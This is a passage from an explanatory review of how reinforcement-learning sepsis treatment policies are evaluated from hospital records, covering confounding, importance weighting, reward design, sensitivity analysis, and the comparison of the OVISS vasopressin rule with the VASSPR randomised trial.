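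| Prospective study | Does the system help in real use? | A silent run, then limited bedside use, then a randomised trial |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last? | Staff monitor doses, overrides and outcomes, and can withdraw the system |

Zhao regards a good estimate from records as an early result rather than an inadequate substitute for a trial. Such an estimate can show which policies lack support in the data before anyone uses them on patients. Describing a high estimate as a clinical improvement is a mistake. Zhao considers randomised trials important "when outcomes and risks demand them", and the outcomes and risks of a vasopressor policy clearly do.

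Zhao also proposes an "evidence card" that would name the highest rung a system has reached, such as silent deployment, assisted use or randomised evaluation. RL-DITR's card would list assisted use, and iNCDSS's would list randomised evaluation. The card would also record when clinicians can override the policy and who is responsible for approving it. Such a card would make it harder to present a simulation as a clinical result, or to credit one system with another's trial.

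The ladder puts the steps in a sensible order but doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before a system moves up, so a developer could pass every stage with a handful of patients at each. Hospitals could set some minimum numbers by calculating how common a complication could still be when no patient has had it. If 300 patients receive the adviser's doses during limited bedside use and none has a particular complication that is almost unknown under usual care, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 1%. That might justify starting a trial but not routine use. If none of the 7,000 patients in the adviser group of a cluster trial has the complication either, the limit falls to about 1 in 2,300.

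## Do clinical records contain what the evaluation needs?

The second rung of Zhao's ladder, identification, depends on whether the data include doctors' main reasons for choosing each dose. Intensive care data often omit them. Zhao describes this as the core problem of acute-care studies, because the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record only partly captures. Unlike a bug or insufficient training, this gap can't be fixed later, because developers can't go back and ask doctors about decisions made years ago.

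### One missing variable

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients with sepsis. Half were mildly ill and half severely ill, but nobody recorded which. Doctors gave a vasopressor to 20 of the mildly ill patients and 80 of the severely ill ones. The drug lowers the death rate among severely ill patients from 50% to 40%, but leaves it at 10% among mildly ill patients.

| Patients | Treated | Treated and died | Untreated | Untreated and died |
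|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 | 2 | 80 | 8 |
| Severe | 80 | 32 | 20 | 10 |
| All | 100 | 34 | 100 | 18 |

An analyst has only the bottom row, in which 34% of treated patients and 18% of untreated patients died. Importance weighting doesn't help, because every patient appears to have had a 50% chance of treatment and so gets the same weight. The estimated death rate is therefore 34% if doctors treat everyone and 18% if they treat no one. The true figures are 25% and 30%. The analyst would recommend withholding a drug that could save ten of these 200 patients.

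If the record included severity, the 20 severe patients who went untreated would each get a weight of 5, and the 80 mild ones a weight of 1.25. The estimate for treating no one would then be (5 × 10 + 1.25 × 8)/200, which is the correct 30%.

Now suppose developers use the same records to build an alarm that predicts death. If they know each patient's severity, the alarm can assign a risk of 10% to mild patients and 42% to severe ones, which gives an AUROC of about 0.71. Without severity, it can use only the treatment, so it assigns 34% to treated patients and 18% to untreated ones, and the AUROC falls to about 0.60. A tester who runs the alarm on held-out patients will see the lower figure and know that the alarm is mediocre, though she may not know which variable is missing. The alarm's forecasts are also correct on average, because 34% of treated patients will die as long as doctors keep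 choosing treatments in the same way.

Testing on held-out patients does not reveal this error in the evaluation of a policy. Among new patients of the same doctors, about 18% of those left untreated would again die, which would seem to confirm the wrong estimate. A missing variable lowers a prediction model's measured accuracy, which a tester can see, but it biases the test of a policy without showing up in the results. A larger database would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 200,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval around the 18% would extend about a quarter of a percentage point either way.

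### Policies that undertreat the sickest patients

Learned sepsis policies show signs of this problem. Gottesman and colleagues found that their policies preferred minimal treatment for the sickest patients, and they blamed a lack of data, since almost none of these patients had gone untreated. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar bias against aggressive treatment and attributes it to confounding, because patients who get more treatment are also more likely to die.

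These explanations call for different remedies. Restricting a policy to common treatments helps with a lack of data but not with confounding. In the example above, doctors chose each option for half the patients, so this restriction would have allowed the harmful policy.

Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, trained policies on data from 7,956 patients with sepsis, using a neural network to estimate the value of each dose. They found errors in the policies' recommendations for both the sickest and the least sick patients. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor, but the policies rarely recommended them. For patients with little organ failure, the policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend a vasopressor. Lu and colleagues suspect that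 the policies did not properly account for how sick patients were.

Confounding also explains why plots of mortality against dose difference are misleading. If a policy never gives the drug, the difference between its dose and the doctor's is the doctor's dose. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality is lowest where the difference is zero, and the useless policy appears to be right. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies produce nearly the same plot, because all the usual dose levels except the highest are tiny on the graph's scale.

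### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) began their criticism in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* with a result from the AI Clinician study. The developers had rebuilt their model 500 times and each time estimated the value of several policies, including one that never gave fluid or vasopressors. This zero-drug policy scored higher than the clinicians in most of the 500 versions, a result that Jeter and colleagues wrote "does not pass the smell test".

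Komorowski and colleagues replied that only the healthiest patients match a policy of giving no drugs, as Gottesman and colleagues had found with their own such policy. They added that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. They argued that if its score had resulted from a bias towards untreated patients, it would have recommended no treatment most of the time.

The point about vasopressors is fair and makes a simple version of the criticism unlikely. The argument about healthy patients explains the strange result but doesn't remove the worry. Importance weights are supposed to correct for untreated patients being healthier, as they did when 20 severe untreated patients stood in for all 100. If never treating still scored too well, either the model's 750 states did not capture how ill patients were, or too few sick patients had gone untreated. The AI Clinician's own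 score came from the same states and method, so it may be unreliable for the same reason.

Jeter and colleagues also tried to recreate the AI Clinician, using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died, and the best policy had an estimated mortality of about 30%. But when the researchers plotted one patient's course, they found that the policy advised no treatment during a 15-hour period, even though her blood pressure was below the recommended target for much of that time. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model, trained on different patients, and that one chosen case proves little. They are right that this case doesn't prove the AI Clinician is at fault.

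However, their other comment on this case supports the critics' argument. The patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, and Komorowski and colleagues thought external factors most probably explained this. If so, the doctors' reason was not in the data, and no algorithm could have learned it from there.

The two teams also disagreed about the second American database, on which the developers had tested the policy. Jeter and colleagues used the study's flow chart to calculate an implausible sepsis rate of 83.5%. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this calculation left out some 900,000 patients without sepsis, and that including them gave a rate of about 10.4%. An objection that is harder to dismiss is that the two databases gave different results for patients who received up to 1.2 litres less fluid than the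 policy recommended. Mortality nearly doubled among these patients in the Boston data, but showed no apparent change in the second database. Differences in how ill the patients were could distort both results, so neither shows the effect of the fluid. But the discrepancy weakens the claim that the second database confirmed the result from the first.

The second database also shows how hard it can be to tell what treatment a patient received. Komorowski and colleagues found more than 10,000 different free-text labels for noradrenaline prescriptions. Many hospitals had not recorded the changing rates of their infusion pumps, so the team had to exclude those hospitals. The exclusion was sensible, but it means the test covered hospitals with unusually good records.

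Even good records may stop early. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) reports that about 72% of patients lacked a complete trajectory in a sepsis dataset that follows patients for 48 hours after the illness begins, mostly because they left intensive care before the 48 hours ended. Patients tend to leave when they improve, so an analyst who keeps only complete trajectories studies a sicker group than the one the policy would treat.

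### What the summary of a patient loses

A variable in the database can still be missing from the evaluation, because developers have to condense each patient's history into a state. When Gottesman and colleagues used 200 clusters of patients instead of 100, the new policy agreed with the original on only 14% of treatment choices, even less than when they changed the random starting point.

When Lu and colleagues left earlier treatment out of the state, the policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point, which they call an obviously harmful strategy. Its average recommended doses were 1.6 to 1.8 times as high for vasopressors and 1.7 to 3.1 times as high for fluids.

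They attribute this to the cumulative harm of too much treatment. A patient who has already had a lot of fluid is less likely to get more and more likely to do badly. If the state omits the earlier fluid, her poor outcome counts against withholding fluid now, and treatment looks better than it is. The missing severity in the 200-patient example had the opposite effect, so analysts can't assume that the records understate the benefit of treatment and correct for that. Lu and colleagues note that three earlier sepsis studies with similar networks all left treatment history out of the state.

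The length of the time step causes a related problem. Vasopressors act almost at once, but the AI Clinician summarises patient data in four-hour steps. Jeter and colleagues describe a patient whose blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step. The average blood pressure for that step may look normal, which would give the algorithm an example of a patient with normal blood pressure who received a vasopressor and did well. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and describe it as a compromise with the available data.

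Lu and colleagues dealt with this by ending each interval when a treatment began and moving later measurements to the next one. They also found that four-hour intervals increased the share of recommendations that included a vasopressor by 40% compared with one-hour intervals. But shorter intervals leave fewer patients for the evaluation. Over 72 hours, a policy makes 18 decisions at four-hour intervals and 72 at one-hour intervals. If it agrees with doctors 80% of the time at each decision, the share of patients whose treatment matches the policy throughout falls from 1.8% to about one in ten million. With the same records, developers can't easily both describe the patient's condition more accurately and keep more patients for the evaluation.

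Limiting the actions an algorithm can choose from can also mislead it. When Gottesman and colleagues let a policy decide only when to put patients on a ventilator, it ventilated them noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The overuse disappeared once the policy could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

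Some choices that affect a policy's recommendations have no clinical meaning. When Lu and colleagues replaced one standard network for summarising patient histories with another, the resulting policy gave fluids much more often. They also repeated the training with different random starting values and got policies that recommended quite different vasopressor doses but had similar estimated values, so the evaluation could not show which policy to use. Lu and colleagues tested only one family of algorithms and could not measure which policies would harm patients, but a patient's vasopressor dose should not depend on a random starting value.

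### Estimating what doctors would have done

The model that estimates the behaviour policy has to be well calibrated, because errors in its probabilities distort the importance weights. Small errors matter most when the probability is low. If doctors choose a treatment 50% of the time and the model estimates 44%, a matching patient's weight is 2.27 instead of 2, which is 14% too high. If they choose it 10% of the time and the model estimates 4%, the same six-point error makes the weight 25 instead of 10, which is 150% too high.

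In *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) measured how errors in estimated action probabilities affect policy evaluation, using a simulated navigation task in which they knew the true probabilities. An average error of 0.06 could shift a policy's estimated value by more than 50%. They then used sepsis records to compare several models' treatment probabilities with the treatments that similar held-out patients had received. They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move between treatments to make the two distributions equal.

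A neural network's error on this measure was 0.21 for patients with the least organ failure and 0.43 for the sickest group. A simpler method, which looks up the most similar patients and counts their treatments, had errors of 0.13 and 0.20. This comparison favours the simpler method, because Raghu and colleagues also used similar patients to define the right answer.

They also ran a fairer test, in which they divided the patients into two groups and used data from one to evaluate the doctors' treatment policy in the other. They then compared the estimate with the real outcomes in the group being evaluated. With a random division, the mean squared error of a weighted estimate was 2.48 for the simpler method and 4.04 for the neural network. Developers could usefully copy this test because it has a known answer. But the same unrecorded reasons influenced treatment in both groups, so passing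 it doesn't rule out confounding.

Better calibration does not always make the evaluation reliable. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues used a standard method to calibrate the behaviour policy on sepsis records. The method moved more of the probabilities towards 0 and 1, which made the largest weights even larger, and some naive policies still outscored the clinicians. Calibration also cannot correct for a missing variable. In the 200-patient example, the estimated 50% chance of treatment is perfectly calibrated because half the patients got the drug, but the evaluation still favours the wrong policy.

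*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* cites research suggesting that clinicians would value help with fluids and vasopressors most in complex cases. Evaluations from records are likely to be least reliable for many of these patients, because estimates for the sickest patients are poor.

### How the reward changes the ranking

Researchers have not agreed on a reward for sepsis. Jeter and colleagues argue that the AI Clinician can't learn the basic connection between blood pressure and vasopressors because its reward is based only on 90-day survival. Its developers answer that doctors already make mistakes by trying to "make the numbers look good". Both concerns are reasonable, and the records can't show which reward is right, because that depends partly on what patients and doctors want.

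*Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* compares policies trained with seven rewards and shows how much can depend on this choice. The policies' estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2%, while the clinicians' figure was 14.5%. Depending on the reward, the same project could have reported a policy estimated to prevent 32 deaths per 1,000 patients or one estimated to cause 27 more. The reward used for the worst policy was also part of the combination used for the best, so it would have been hard to predict which would do well.

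Different rewards should produce different policies, so this spread is not a fault in itself. It would even be useful if the evaluation could reliably identify the best policy, but the experiments in *Position* give reason to doubt that it can. Luo and colleagues compared ten policies on nine measures, in 13 groups of patients, with three rewards and five random seeds, for a total of 17,550 evaluations. Four of the policies came from reinforcement learning and one imitated clinicians. The other five were deliberately naive and included random doses, no drugs, and the maximum dose of every drug.

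When the reward was based on an early-warning score for deterioration, the clinicians' actual result was −4.39 (closer to zero is better). Weighted importance sampling scored random doses at −3.84, better than the clinicians and three of the four learned policies. A doubly robust estimator scored the maximum-dose policy at −0.19, the second-best score of the ten. Most tellingly, it scored the policy that imitated clinicians at −0.36, when that score should have been close to the clinicians' own −4.39.

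The ranking changed with the reward. When the reward was survival alone, learned policies generally beat the naive ones, and conservative Q-learning won most often. With a reward based on organ failure, every learned policy won less often than plain imitation. A team that had tried only one of these rewards could honestly have reported a clear result for or against the learned policies, depending on which reward it chose.

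### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

One response to these criticisms is to estimate how much the missing information could affect the result. Sensitivity analysis does this by replacing the single estimate with a range that allows for an unrecorded factor of an assumed strength.

A simple version works for the 200 patients. The odds of treatment are the probability of getting it divided by the probability of not getting it, so the records suggest odds of 1 for everyone. Suppose a hidden factor could multiply or divide those odds by at most Γ. Of the patients who received the treatment that a policy recommends, let d be the number who died and s the number who survived. In this example, the highest and lowest possible death rates under the policy are

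$$\frac{\Gamma d}{\Gamma d + s} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{d}{d + \Gamma s}$$

If Γ is 1, there is no hidden factor, and the estimates are 18% for treating no one and 34% for treating everyone. If Γ is 2, the ranges are 10% to 31% and 20% to 51%. They overlap, so the analyst can no longer conclude that withholding the drug is safer. The ranges begin to overlap when Γ is about 1.5, so even a fairly weak hidden factor could reverse the result.

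This would have prevented the harmful recommendation, but it would not have led the analyst to the right one. Severity in the example changes the odds by a factor of 4, and at that value the ranges overlap, at 5% to 47% and 11% to 67%. She also has to choose Γ without seeing the hidden factor. Clinicians can only offer their judgement about whether anything missing from the record is likely to matter more than, say, blood pressure or lactate.

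With a series of decisions, the ranges can quickly become too wide to be useful. If a hidden factor could distort a patient's weight by 10% at each of 18 steps, the total distortion could be more than fivefold. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) therefore assumes that the hidden factor mainly affects one decision, which gives much narrower worst-case bounds. In simulations of sepsis treatment and of support for autistic children, the bounds showed that some results were robust and others were fragile.

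The assumption could suit a single early decision, such as whether to start a vasopressor at once because of something the doctor saw on arrival. It suits the rest of an intensive-care stay less well, because a doctor who notices mottled skin at eight will probably look again at noon. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives bounds for treatment that continues indefinitely, but demonstrates them on an artificial grid rather than on clinical data.

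A different measure, the E-value, is the smallest strength of hidden factor that could fully explain away a result. If one group's risk is RR times the other's, it is

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR - 1)}$$

The treated patients in the example died 34/18, or about 1.9, times as often as the untreated, which gives an E-value of about 3.2. To fully explain this difference, a hidden factor would need to be at least 3.2 times as common among treated patients and to multiply the risk of death by at least 3.2. Severe illness meets both conditions, since it is four times as common among the treated and multiplies the risk by four or five.

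A high E-value can still be falsely reassuring. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* points out that the measure deals only with factors outside the analysis. In its stroke data, the reward partly reflected how severe the stroke was on arrival, so a policy could seem to earn a high reward because its patients had started with milder strokes. The E-value doesn't test for this, so the researchers compared results with and without the suspect parts of the design.

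### Reviewing patients one at a time

Clinicians can sometimes recognise an implausible claim about one patient even when they can't judge an average over thousands. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) uses this to find faults in a policy. The method estimates how real patients' recorded courses would have changed under the new policy, then picks out the patients with the largest predicted differences for doctors to review.

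Suppose the model predicts that a man who died would have survived with less fluid. A doctor who reads his notes may find that he had moved to comfort care, and that the fluid had nothing to do with his death. The team can then exclude such patients or add the missing variable. Reviewing the notes gives doctors some chance of noticing such hidden faults, but only if the notes contain more than the data the algorithm used.

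The predictions depend on the model of how patients respond to treatment being right, although it comes from the same incomplete records. They also depend on an assumption about how the chance factors that affected a patient's outcome would carry over to a different treatment. No data, even from a randomised trial, can confirm this assumption, because nobody can observe the same patient under both treatments.

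*Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) used Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator to test the danger of hidden variables. One in five simulated patients had diabetes, but the analysis did not include it. Estimates that ignored this confounding were inaccurate, with much larger errors for the patients with diabetes. When the researchers allowed for confounding, the method assumed more of it than there was for patients without diabetes, and so tended to underestimate their possible improvement. This caution protects some patients but can overlook treatments that could help others.

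*Trajectory Inspection* (2020) describes a simpler form of review, in which clinicians compare a patient's real hospital course with the one the model predicts under its own policy. When the researchers applied this to a sepsis policy, they found that the model predicted some patients would leave intensive care while still on vasopressors. An average value would not have revealed this basic mistake. But clinicians can review only a small share of cases, and they spot an impossible recovery more easily than one that is merely too optimistic.

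### Reporting rules and smaller questions

Reporting guidelines make weak evaluations easier to recognise. In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues proposed that readers ask whether the system had all the variables that influence doctors' decisions, how large the effective sample was, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Luo and colleagues would also compare every system with naive policies and with imitation of clinicians. If a study finds that random doses outperform the doctors, readers know to distrust its other estimates. These checks take very little effort, so there is little reason to leave them out.

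However, a policy can pass every check and still be harmful. In the 200-patient example, a careful team would report a large effective sample, good overlap and a well-calibrated behaviour policy. Only a clinician who asked about severity would find the problem. Guidelines help teams put that question to the right person, but she still has to know the answer.

Lu and colleagues suggest using the records for a narrower purpose than evaluating a complete policy. Researchers could train many versions of a policy with different reasonable settings and look for situations in which the versions recommend the same treatment. Epidemiologists could then study these recommendations one at a time with more stable methods. Agreement would not prove a recommendation right, since all the versions would have learned from the same patients and could share the same error. But doctors can more easily check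 for unrecorded reasons behind a single decision than behind all the decisions a policy covers.

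## Do estimates from records agree with later trials?

If a hidden factor has biased an estimate from records, a randomised trial of the same treatment should give a different answer. In sepsis, the closest comparison concerns one decision, when to add vasopressin. Doctors usually begin with noradrenaline (norepinephrine in American papers). If blood pressure stays low, guidelines suggest adding vasopressin, a hormone that narrows blood vessels in a different way, but they don't give a firm noradrenaline dose for doing so. In 2025, a reinforcement-learning study of past records favoured starting vasopressin earlier than doctors usually do. In October 2026, news outlets reported that a large trial of earlier vasopressin had found no improvement in survival.

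### The rule learned from records

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) describes the reinforcement-learning study, known as OVISS. The researchers trained a rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and evaluated it on 10,845 others, 628 from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. All the patients were in septic shock and already receiving noradrenaline. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule determines whether to start vasopressin, but not the dose or when to stop. It is therefore a much narrower policy than the AI Clinician's.

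The reward combined survival with short-term measures, as listed in *OVISS*, The Bottom Line's review for intensive-care doctors. The algorithm gained 1 point for every hour a patient survived and lost 20 if the patient died. It gained 3 points if the organ-failure score improved over the next six hours, and 1 point each for a fall in lactate, a recovery from low blood pressure and a reduction in the noradrenaline dose.

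In the external data, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of patients, while doctors started it in 31%. The median noradrenaline dose at the start of vasopressin was 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute under the rule and 0.37 under the doctors. The rule would also have started the drug sooner after the onset of shock (a median of 4 hours, compared with 5) and in patients with less organ failure.

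Local habits may explain part of the difference in timing. Doctors at the California hospitals started vasopressin at a median dose of 0.14, whereas those in the Pennsylvania hospital group that supplied most of the external patients waited until 0.6. A rule that reproduced the California timing would start the drug early by Pennsylvania standards. But local habits can't explain why the rule recommended the drug for so many patients, because the California doctors gave it to only about a quarter of theirs.

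The rule's reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). For the held-out California patients alone, the interval ran from −48 to 129. The reward combines deaths with laboratory values, so the difference can't be converted into a number of lives saved.

The team therefore analysed deaths separately, comparing hours when the doctor's action matched the rule with hours when it did not, after weighting the data to balance recorded differences between patients. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when care matched the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). About 40% of the external patients died, and multiplying their odds by 0.81 would reduce that to about 35%. This conversion is rough because the analysis worked hour by hour, but five fewer deaths per 100 patients would be a very large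 effect for a change in the timing of one drug.

Few patients received exactly what the rule advised. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and whose doctors gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line warns that when a rule and the doctors differ this much, a few heavily weighted cases can make the result unstable. Kalimouttou and colleagues capped the weights to limit this.

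### How little it would take to explain the result

Kalimouttou and colleagues report an E-value of 1.46. The E-value formula uses a ratio of risks, and when deaths are common, statisticians usually approximate that ratio by the square root of the odds ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and its inverse is 1.11, so

$$E = 1.11 + \sqrt{1.11 \times 0.11} \approx 1.46$$

An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it were about 1.46 times as common when care departed from the rule and made death 1.46 times as likely. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval, 0.91, gives 1.27, so a factor of that strength would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

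These are low standards for septic shock. The model had no information about the source of the infection or when doctors had brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), who use OVISS as a teaching case in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the model lacked data on antibiotics and culture results. A patient on the wrong antibiotic may need more and more noradrenaline and then die, regardless of when doctors start vasopressin.

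The OVISS team also ran two falsification tests, which look for effects where there should be none. The first found no association between matching the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour. This is only mildly reassuring. The test could not have detected confounding by severity, because being sicker makes patients more likely to die but not more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour than an even-numbered one. The second test found no clear association between mortality and a blanket policy of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock (odds ratio 1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30). The team treated that policy as one that should have no effect, but it is also a simple form of early treatment, and there was no sign in the records that it helped.

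The result also depended on the study's design. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant when the team weighted every component of the reward equally, or when they used two-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor γ from 0.99 to 0.95, which gives later rewards less weight, changed the odds ratio to 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

Critics interpret the reward result differently. The Bottom Line's reviewer sees a small change that removed the benefit, and considers the point values arbitrary. Under those values, a patient who leaves intensive care for a ward after 24 hours earns the same survival score as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours. Murray and colleagues reply, in effect, that equal weights were a poor test because they made death count for even less. They would prefer a version in which the small rewards can never add up to more than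 the penalty for dying. In the original version, a patient who improves on every measure earns up to 7 points an hour, so three such hours can outweigh that penalty.

The reward may also have favoured vasopressin for a reason unrelated to survival. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so adding it lets doctors reduce the noradrenaline dose, which earns a point. The usual organ-failure score includes the noradrenaline dose but not vasopressin, so the lower dose can also improve that score and earn 3 more points. An algorithm could therefore learn to start vasopressin in nearly everyone, even if the drug saved no lives.

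### A trial of earlier vasopressin

While the OVISS team was working with old records, Intermountain Health, a hospital group in Utah and Idaho, was running a randomised trial of almost the same question. The trial's *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of the trial, called VASSPR. Thirteen hospitals alternated monthly between two strategies, with the first chosen at random. Depending on the month, the advice was to add vasopressin once other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 micrograms of noradrenaline per kilogram per minute.

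The trial ran through the hospitals' ordinary computer systems. Standard sepsis orders included vasopressin with that month's threshold, a pop-up reminded doctors who had left it out, and nurses started the drug when the dose reached the threshold. Doctors could still ignore the advice for any patient. The analysis counted every patient in the group assigned to their hospital that month, whatever treatment they received. VASSPR therefore tested the advice as hospital staff used it in practice, much like the trials that a treatment policy would need.

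Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026) reports the result, published in *JAMA*. Among 3,959 adults treated between February 2024 and July 2025, neither 28-day survival nor the other measures of recovery differed significantly between the strategies. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin, but the researchers found no meaningful effect on patients' outcomes.

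The OVISS reward had no term for heart function, and the rule had no access to heart scans. If early vasopressin strains some patients' hearts, the algorithm could have learned this only indirectly, through changes in blood pressure, organ failure or survival.

| | OVISS | VASSPR |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier treatment | Individual rule, median dose 0.20 | Threshold of 0.1 |
| Later treatment | Doctors' own choices, median dose 0.37 | Threshold of 0.4 |
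| What decided the timing | Doctors' judgement | Random assignment of hospital and month, with doctors free to depart from it |
| Patients | 10,217 in the external data | 3,959 |
| Main outcome | Death in hospital | Death within 28 days |
| Result | Odds ratio 0.81 when care matched the rule | No significant difference |

### How fair is the comparison?

The VASSPR trial tested a conclusion many readers had drawn from OVISS. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the intensive-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes better decisions than clinicians, but did show that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier". VASSPR is strong evidence against a large general benefit from earlier vasopressin.

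It is weaker evidence against the rule itself, which did not apply one threshold to everybody. Among patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin, it recommended starting at a noradrenaline dose of 0.08 or less in a quarter and at 0.45 or more in another quarter. By the rule's standard, a fixed threshold of 0.1 would start vasopressin too early for many patients, and one of 0.4 would start it too late for many others. According to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*, outcomes in the OVISS data were worse when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the rule advised. Confounding could easily produce that pattern, because doctors are likely to start vasopressin sooner in patients who are deteriorating faster.

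Suppose that early vasopressin saves 25 of every 500 patients with one type of sepsis and kills 25 of every 500 with another. A trial comparing two fixed thresholds in 1,000 patients, half of each type, would find no difference on average. A rule that recognised the two types could still save 25 more lives than either threshold. VASSPR does not rule this out, but anyone who defends the rule must now argue that its benefit comes from choosing the right patients rather than from treating earlier. That claim is more demanding, and the records support it less directly.

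Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 27.6%. VASSPR enrolled nearly twice as many. At those death rates, and ignoring the small effect of clustering by hospital, a 95% interval would extend about three percentage points either side of the observed difference. Europa Press does not report the difference, but if it was close to zero, the trial could not rule out a benefit of two or three deaths prevented per 100 patients.

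A real benefit is harder to detect when many patients get the same treatment under both strategies. The planners expected about 30% of patients never to need a noradrenaline dose of 0.1, so the strategies would treat them identically. If, for example, 70% of the remaining patients got vasopressin at that dose in months assigned to the early strategy, and 20% got it that soon in months assigned to the late strategy because their doctors chose to, the trial would have changed the treatment of only half of the remaining patients. A true benefit of five percentage points would then appear as 2.5 points among those remaining patients and less than 2 points overall, which VASSPR would probably have missed. Judging how far the trial contradicts OVISS therefore requires knowing the proportion of patients who got vasopressin in each group, which the investigators planned to monitor.

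Earlier trials also give reason to doubt a benefit as large as the one in OVISS. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled estimate in which vasopressin and similar drugs multiplied the risk of death by 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The hypothetical fall from 40% to 35% is a ratio of 0.88. It would be surprising if the timing of vasopressin mattered more than whether patients got it at all, though it could if the drug helped early and harmed late. The OVISS team found some support for early use in the 2008 VASST trial, where vasopressin seemed to help patients with less severe shock. But the evidence that its effect differed between less and more severe shock was weak (P = 0.10), and VASSPR weakens it further.

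### Other records, other answers

Other studies of hospital records disagree about when to start vasopressin and which measure of timing matters. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, describes one in which patients receiving 28 micrograms of noradrenaline a minute when they started vasopressin had nearly twice the odds of death of those receiving 9. At 72 micrograms, the odds were nearly four times as high. The time since the onset of shock was not significantly associated with mortality after the analysis adjusted for noradrenaline dose and lactate.

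For a patient weighing 80 kilograms, 9 and 28 micrograms a minute are about 0.11 and 0.35 micrograms per kilogram per minute, close to the two thresholds in VASSPR. If waiting until the higher dose caused the odds of death to double, early treatment would reduce a 40% death rate to 25%. Even with the dilution in the example above, the difference across the whole trial would be about five percentage points, which VASSPR would probably have detected. The difference in the records is more likely to arise because patients who need 28 micrograms a minute are sicker than patients who need 9. This conflict between records and a trial is clearer than the one involving OVISS, because both comparisons concern the dose at which treatment starts.

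*Vasopressin Initiation as a Second-Line VasoPressor in Early Septic Shock (VISPSS)* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether dose or timing matters. From a group of 302 patients, it matched 73 who had started vasopressin below 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute with 73 similar patients who had started at or above it. A lower starting dose did not shorten the time on vasopressors, but starting within four hours was associated with faster recovery from shock. In a 2026 study of 628 patients, summarised by Epocrates, mortality also rose with delay in adding either vasopressin or the steroid hydrocortisone. But patients who got hydrocortisone first died less often than those who got vasopressin first (37.3% against 53.3%), so the timing of vasopressin may matter less than which drug is given first.

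Records from a single hospital pointed towards a middle course between starting vasopressin early and starting it late. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) examined 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol called for vasopressin at a threshold of 0.25 and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they did not. Among the patients treated outside the protocol, new atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, was more common after an early start (47.4%) than when doctors withheld vasopressin beyond the threshold (13.2%). The early-start figure represents only nine of 19 patients, and de Nadal warns that confounding could explain the results.

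In both OVISS and the single-hospital study, patients did better when their care followed the rule being studied, even though the two rules differ. Each rule may be right for its own patients, but the patients whose care followed it may also have been easier to treat. The same may be true of the patients whose doses matched the AI Clinician's.

### Less fluid and more vasopressor

The AI Clinician can be compared more loosely with later trials. On average, it recommended less fluid than doctors gave and more frequent vasopressors, and two large trials have since tested a general shift in that direction. CLOVERS enrolled 1,563 adults at 60 American centres, according to the Vanderbilt University Medical Center release *Study of two sepsis interventions finds identical outcomes* (2023). After some initial fluid, one group received restricted fluid and earlier vasopressors, while the other received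 more fluid before vasopressors. The restricted group got about two litres less over 24 hours. By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted group had died before going home, compared with 14.9% of the other group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.4 percentage points in favour of restriction to 2.6 points against it.

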